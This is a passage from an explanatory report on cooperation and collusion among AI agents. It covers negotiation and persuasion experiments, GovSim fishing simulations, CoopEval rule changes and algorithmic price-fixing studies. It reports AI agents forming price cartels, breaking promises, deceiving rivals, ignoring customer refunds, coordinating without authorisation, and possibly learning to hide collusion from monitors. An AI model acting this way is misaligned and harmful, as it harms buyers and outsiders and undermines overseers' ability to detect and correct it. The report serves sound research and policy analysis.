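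The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from negotiating and how much from practising on dilemmas. They also did not ask any people to judge the results, whereas in tests of the Habermas Machine the people who disagreed ranked the statements themselves. The model could also learn to give in, because the reward makes any agreement that scores above zero better than holding out. Giving in is harmless between two copies of one model, since neither has anything to lose, but a patient whose agent gives in easily could lose an appointment to an agent trained to win. A habit of going along with other agents has other dangers too.

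### Persuading people to cooperate

AI can also be used to try to change how people behave in a group. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people to play a game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If contributions averaged at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. If they fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost everything for that round.

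In some groups, players made a first choice, talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The researchers told the assistant to encourage either larger or smaller contributions. Personalised versions of the assistant also adapted their arguments to whether a player tended to share or to put themselves first.

| What players received | Successful rounds out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
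|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| A fixed cooperative message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants helped mainly in the first round. The selfish assistants did more harm than the cooperative ones did good, and the harm lasted for the whole game. Their advice wasn't good even for the players who received it, because players lose the tokens they kept if the group fails.

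The selfish assistants typically asked players to give 2 or 3 fewer tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for about 1 more. Groups without an assistant already succeeded in three quarters of rounds, which left more room for harm than for improvement. For both reasons, the results don't establish that people are easier to corrupt than to improve.

The game itself may also explain why the harm lasted. If the other four players give 24 tokens in total, a player who gives 6 saves the group and keeps 4, while one who gives 5 can expect to keep only 1 on average. But if the others give 15, even a contribution of 10 can't save the group, and the best choice is to give nothing, so people who expect failure have good reason to stop contributing.

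A related experiment suggests the asymmetry is not limited to AI. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default amount to take from a shared resource. A high default made them take more and a low one made them take less. Both effects wore off, but the effect of the low default wore off faster.

### One selfish member

The selfish assistants advised everyone in their groups, but trained cooperation may fail under much less pressure. GovSim, a simulation introduced in 2024, can test whether it does. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills.

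*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used this lake to test how a model's beliefs about people affect a group. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented documents about how people use AI. Most users wanted to help others in one set of documents and to exploit them in the other. The researchers then formed groups from these models and from a reference model trained on neither set.

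| Group | Runs in which the fish lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Four reference agents and one prosocial agent | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four reference agents and one antisocial agent | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

The lone antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10 each. That leaves 36.7 tons, which double to 73.4. If nobody changed their catch, the lake would be empty in the third month. The four reference agents objected, and the antisocial agent apologised and promised to take less. It broke such promises in 82% of the following months. In one run, it privately planned to take 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because the difference would be easy to explain away.

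The reference agents could complain, but in the game they had no way to fine or exclude the cheat, so their good behaviour depended on everyone else's.

The all-prosocial groups did worse than the reference groups. An agent can believe that people mean well without knowing how to manage a lake, and that belief can make it easier to exploit. In a separate game, models could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, prosocial models still sent $4.30 on average, while antisocial models sent almost nothing.

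Some of these results depend on the model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the lake experiment with OLMo, the reference groups collapsed half the time, although replacing one agent had a similar effect. The training used invented documents instead of human feedback, so the study shows how fragile a cooperative group can be but doesn't test RLHF's effect on that fragility.

### Cooperation under different rules

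In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the games without changing the models. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas against each other, each told to maximise its own points. The researchers then ran the games again with repeated play, public records of past behaviour, or the mediators and contracts that cooperative AI researchers favour. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

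In the table, 0% means the models earned as much as they would have if nobody cooperated, and 100% as much as if everyone did. The last column shows the results after 1,000 rounds of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rule | Initial result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Records of partners and of those they had played | 23% | Not measured |
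| Records of partners only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection works against cooperation when cheats score higher. At the clinic that checks nothing, suppose half the agents are honest, half exaggerate, and they meet at random. Honest agents average 1.5 points and exaggerators average 3. If each type's share of the population grows in proportion to its score, the honest share falls from a half to a third, and then to 18%. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated without added rules, disappeared in this way. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, selection favoured the models that cooperated well.

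This is a problem for anyone who hopes to solve the matter by training cooperative agents. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such training works only if users and developers choose to use it, and competition rewards those who don't. But their 7% shouldn't be read as a measure of how selfish the models are, because the models were told to be selfish.

Rules don't guarantee cooperation either. The researchers prove that each type of rule can make cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection remains one too, so the agents still have to find the better equilibrium. With public records they mostly failed to find it, and they cooperated even less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A clinic whose patients' agents rarely meet twice would depend on reputation, so it would have to train agents to use the records sensibly.

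### Letting people vote on the rules

Human feedback can also train the rules a group follows. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes to design a rule for sharing money. In an investment game with four players, one player started each round with 10 coins and the others with between 2 and 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

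Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it.

| How the rule divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

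Each rule has a weakness. Equal division rewards people who contribute nothing, and proportional division preserves the initial inequality. The last rule gives the richest player 2.5 coins for contributing 5, so rich players tend to contribute less and the fund shrinks.

The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. Finally, new groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last round for real money.

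The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by the number of coins each player contributed, and 54.5% against division by the share of their own coins each player contributed. It mostly rewarded players for the share they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each, the AI's rule got 47.4% of votes against division by share, which is too close to tell which rule players preferred.

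The team also trained a rival rule on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, but 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When players started with unequal amounts, the rival rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. The richest player then stopped contributing, and everyone did worse.

That result also shows that the minority, the richest player, was protected by being able to withhold money that the others wanted. A patient with a rare disease has no such leverage over the clinic's other patients, so a rule trained to win a majority could leave that patient with nothing.

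Systems can also be trained on targets other than votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to maximise players' total return by allocating a shared resource. The system encouraged people to keep giving back enough to sustain the resource. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes.

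### Changing the agents or changing the rules

Training the agents can be enough when they share a goal and one developer controls them all, as in the phone factory. No agent there can gain by cheating, so the main task is to collect varied enough data. Training could also be enough at a clinic that runs every patient's agent itself, since nobody could bring in an agent trained to exaggerate. The clinic would still have to decide how to weigh the patients' interests.

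If patients bring their own agents, good training has to reach nearly all of them. If each of 20 agents independently has a 95% chance of being honest, the chance that all 20 are honest is only 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. Many groups can tolerate a few cheats, but in the lake case one could ruin the result. When that is true and agents gain by cheating, the rules have to change, for instance to require checking claims against medical records.

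None of the studies that trained agents to cooperate used judgments from real people. Only the work on sharing money used people's votes, and it used them to train a rule rather than agents. Training a rule may be the easier use of human feedback, because people who could never review a million bookings can still compare living under two different rules. Players in the investment game could make that comparison after ten rounds under each rule. Patients would need much longer, and those whose appointments the clinic kept moving might leave before the vote.

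## When cooperation among AI agents works against people

Two agents at the clinic could agree to swap appointments whenever their patients' plans change, and never return a slot to the clinic. Both patients would be pleased, and if developers trained the agents on those patients' ratings, the practice would spread. The clinic would then have no open appointments for a sick person calling for the first time.

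Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or breaks the limits set for the agents. The agents may harm outsiders without any ill will, simply because nobody asked them to serve those people. The best-studied form is price fixing, where economists can measure what the group gains and what everyone else loses.

### What sellers gain and buyers lose

Suppose three pharmacies each buy test kits for $10 apiece and use an AI agent to set their price. Patients go to the cheapest pharmacy and split evenly if prices are equal. At $10, 100 patients would buy a kit, and each extra dollar reduces that number by 10. A patient's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

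| Price | Patients who buy | Pharmacies' total profit | Patients' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $0 | $500 |
| $11 | 90 | $90 | $405 |
| $13 | 70 | $210 | $245 |
| $15 | 50 | $250 | $125 |

If the agents compete, each can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls to about $10. If they cooperate, their best price is $15. The pharmacies then gain $250 in total, or about $83 each, and the patients lose $375. The 50 patients who still buy pay $5 more each, which is the pharmacies' $250 gain. The other $125 is lost because another 50 people go without a kit that was worth more to them than it cost to supply.

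The pharmacies face a social dilemma. An agent that drops its price to $14 while the others stay at $15 sells 60 kits and makes $240 instead of $83. A researcher who looked only at the three agents' profits would call the price war a failure and the cartel a success.

The remedies for social dilemmas also work for cartels. Suppose the agents respond to any price cut by competing forever. An agent can make almost $250 once by undercutting, or $83 in every round by keeping to $15. Keeping to $15 is more profitable if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. With eight pharmacies, that chance must be at least 7/8. The contracts that did so well in Tewolde and colleagues' games would also help a cartel, because an agent that had signed one would lose money by undercutting.

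### Pricing experiments before and after language models

Economists were studying collusion between pricing programs before language models could run a business. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated simple learning programs that set prices without communicating. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically charged more than the competitive price. They had also learned to punish undercutting without being told to. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

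German petrol stations began using pricing software widely around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. They inferred adoption from changes in the stations' pricing, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it comes from a real market with real customers.

Sara Fish and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went.

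In 2026, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In some runs the agents had a private channel and used it to collude. In the first round, one agent told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In other runs they had no direct way to communicate, but they could see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

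The main change since 2020 is how quickly pricing programs can arrive at high prices. Calvano's programs had to learn by trial and error that high prices are profitable, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about price wars when it sets its first price. A regulator who watches for a slow rise in prices may therefore have very little time to notice an increase.

The result from the public board is harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs also end up with equal prices when they compete fully, as the pharmacies do at $10. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they are higher than competition would produce. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report the prices. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence, though even there the agents were pursuing the profit goal the researchers had given them, which didn't include buyers'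 interests.

### Does training teach agents to collude?

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that OpenAI partly blames subagent training for the unauthorised coordination it reported in August 2026, because the training made agents more willing to defer to one another. OpenAI's written explanation is narrower. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company trains models to delegate tasks to subagents and share information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes this habit generalised, so agents sometimes tried to collaborate when the tool was switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that agents adopted goals from one another, but it lists this as a separate problem and doesn't trace it to subagent training.

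The evidence for the narrower claim comes from a review of one training run. Unauthorised communication stayed at about the same rate overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agents repeated whatever had earned them a reward, since OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded rule-breaking. A direct test would train two copies of a model, only one with subagent tasks, and compare how readily each gave up its own assignment when another agent asked.

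Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a contest called Vending-Bench Arena in which agents compete, each managing a vending machine at the same location. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went to extreme lengths to beat its rivals there and formed a cartel. Anthropic also disclosed similar behaviour. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of the company's document, lists price collusion, deception and false claims among the results of the model's stronger drive to win.

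Anthropic suspected that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had caused this behaviour, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs could no longer find the deception and power-seeking. Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared is therefore too strong. Removing the training may have stopped the deception but only reduced the collusion.

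Opus 4.8 also did much worse at the business than previous Opus and Sonnet models. Its honesty may have cost it money, but so may its lack of training in business skills.

The improvement didn't carry over to a later model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Successive models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of training.

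A general assessment of a model's alignment may not predict how the model behaves when it runs a business. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 misbehaved much less than Opus 4.7 and about as little as Mythos Preview, which it called its best-aligned model. But Andon Labs had seen Mythos Preview deceive others and seek power when it ran a simulated business.

### Fixing one failure can cause another

Anderson argues that every way of training agents in groups has its own hazard. Agents that train only as teammates may learn to defer too easily, which makes large-scale collusion more likely. If developers reward each member for its contribution, agents may exaggerate what they did, let others do the work, or hide their methods so nobody else can take the credit. Agents that train as rivals may learn to exploit and threaten.

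OpenAI plans to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anthropic had trouble with similar training, which OpenAI may avoid if its models learn which instructions to distrust rather than becoming suspicious of other agents in general.

In one of Anthropic's experiments on trust, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The Sonnet models needed to be more suspicious. But in the hiring and investment decisions that Anthropic also tested, groups failed because members gave too little weight to facts that only one of them knew. Making every agent more suspicious would help with the liar but make the hiring and investment decisions worse.

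Willingness to cooperate doesn't seem to be a single trait that developers can turn up or down. Anthropic's seller agents agreed on prices within three rounds, which would hurt buyers. But when its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk and cooperation would have hurt nobody, they all adopted the same strategy, defected at the same time, and ended up worse off.

Anderson also warns that punishing collusion whenever a monitor detects it may only teach agents to hide it.

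Simon (2026) adds in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs or exceeding its authority. For example, tools that let agents verify one another's identity make it safer for them to work together, but they help a cartel just as much.

### Giving outsiders a say

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that better cooperation can harm people left out of the group, and that collusion can undermine competition that benefits society. They hope that gains in cooperative skill will be widely shared. In that case, the pharmacies' patients would have a skilled agent too, which could offer the cartel $300 to sell at $10. The pharmacies would get $300 instead of $250, and the patients would keep $200 instead of $125, but the patients had $500 when the pharmacies competed. Bargaining recovers the value the cartel wasted but doesn't undo the cartel, because the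 patients would still face cartel prices if they refused to pay.

Developers could instead put outsiders into the goal itself. Suppose the pharmacies' agents maximise

pharmacies' profit + w × patients' gain

where w is the weight on the patients. The best price for the group is then 10 + 10(1 − w)/(2 − w) dollars.

| Weight on patients, w | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | $15.00 | $13.33 | $10.91 | $10.00 |

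Giving outsiders' interests half weight in the agents' goal removes only a third of the price increase, so merely including them isn't enough. Choosing the weight also means deciding whose interests count, and agents can't settle that dispute by cooperating better.

Human feedback could supply this goal only if it came from both pharmacies and patients, with a rule for combining the two. Pharmacies rating their own agents would favour a price of $15. Patients would favour $10 over $15, but they would like $8 even more, and at that price the pharmacies would close.

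None of these pricing experiments tested agents whose goals included buyers' interests. Fish and colleagues found that the wording of an agent's instructions affects prices, which suggests that telling agents to consider buyers' interests could have some effect. A pharmacy would still have to accept an agent that earns it less.

### Competition law

Competition law protects buyers without requiring sellers to care about them. The United States and the European Union both prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, and these bans can cover agreements carried out through software. In 2015, David Topkins, an American poster seller, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with rivals, which included writing code to carry out their agreement.

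An agreement on minimum prices made over a private channel seems to be exactly what antitrust laws prohibit. But American courts have generally allowed companies to match a rival's public price when there is no agreement between them. Banning messages between agents could therefore leave prices as high as before, because the agents could still match each other's public prices.

Agents may also recognise a legal boundary and work around it for profit. A model described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* seemed to do this. Across six runs of the vending contest, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and carry no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol treated customers better, paying $655 in refunds, and still won.

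As with exaggeration at the clinic, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. If a regulator catches one round in ten, each pharmacy's fine has to be more than $833. Someone, presumably the pharmacy, also has to be liable for the fine.

Marketplace rules may work better where there is no agreement to prosecute. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied online platforms that show sellers to more customers if they cut their prices. In simulations with learning programs, such rules could benefit buyers, though sometimes only when the rules took account of sellers' past behaviour. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed remedies, but the programs were much simpler than language models, which might recognise the rule and plan around it.

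### Mixing model families

A single agent that refuses to collude can undermine a cartel. Among the pharmacies, that agent protects the patients, provided it can supply them all. In the lake experiment, where cooperation was beneficial, one selfish agent ruined the result for everyone. If each of eight agents had an independent 80% chance of joining a cartel, all eight would join only 17% of the time, but copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent.

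This is an argument for having competitors use models from different developers, as is Anthropic's observation that similar agents can make competition disappear. But the vending contest mixed model families, and a cartel still formed. According to Claude World, a fan site, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Sellers have the same reason to join a cartel even if their models have different habits.

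Mixing model families may be more useful for monitoring, because a monitor, unlike a rival seller, doesn't have to share in the profits. Anderson recommends that the model watching a group of agents come from a different family, so that whatever makes the agents go wrong is less likely to affect the monitor too.
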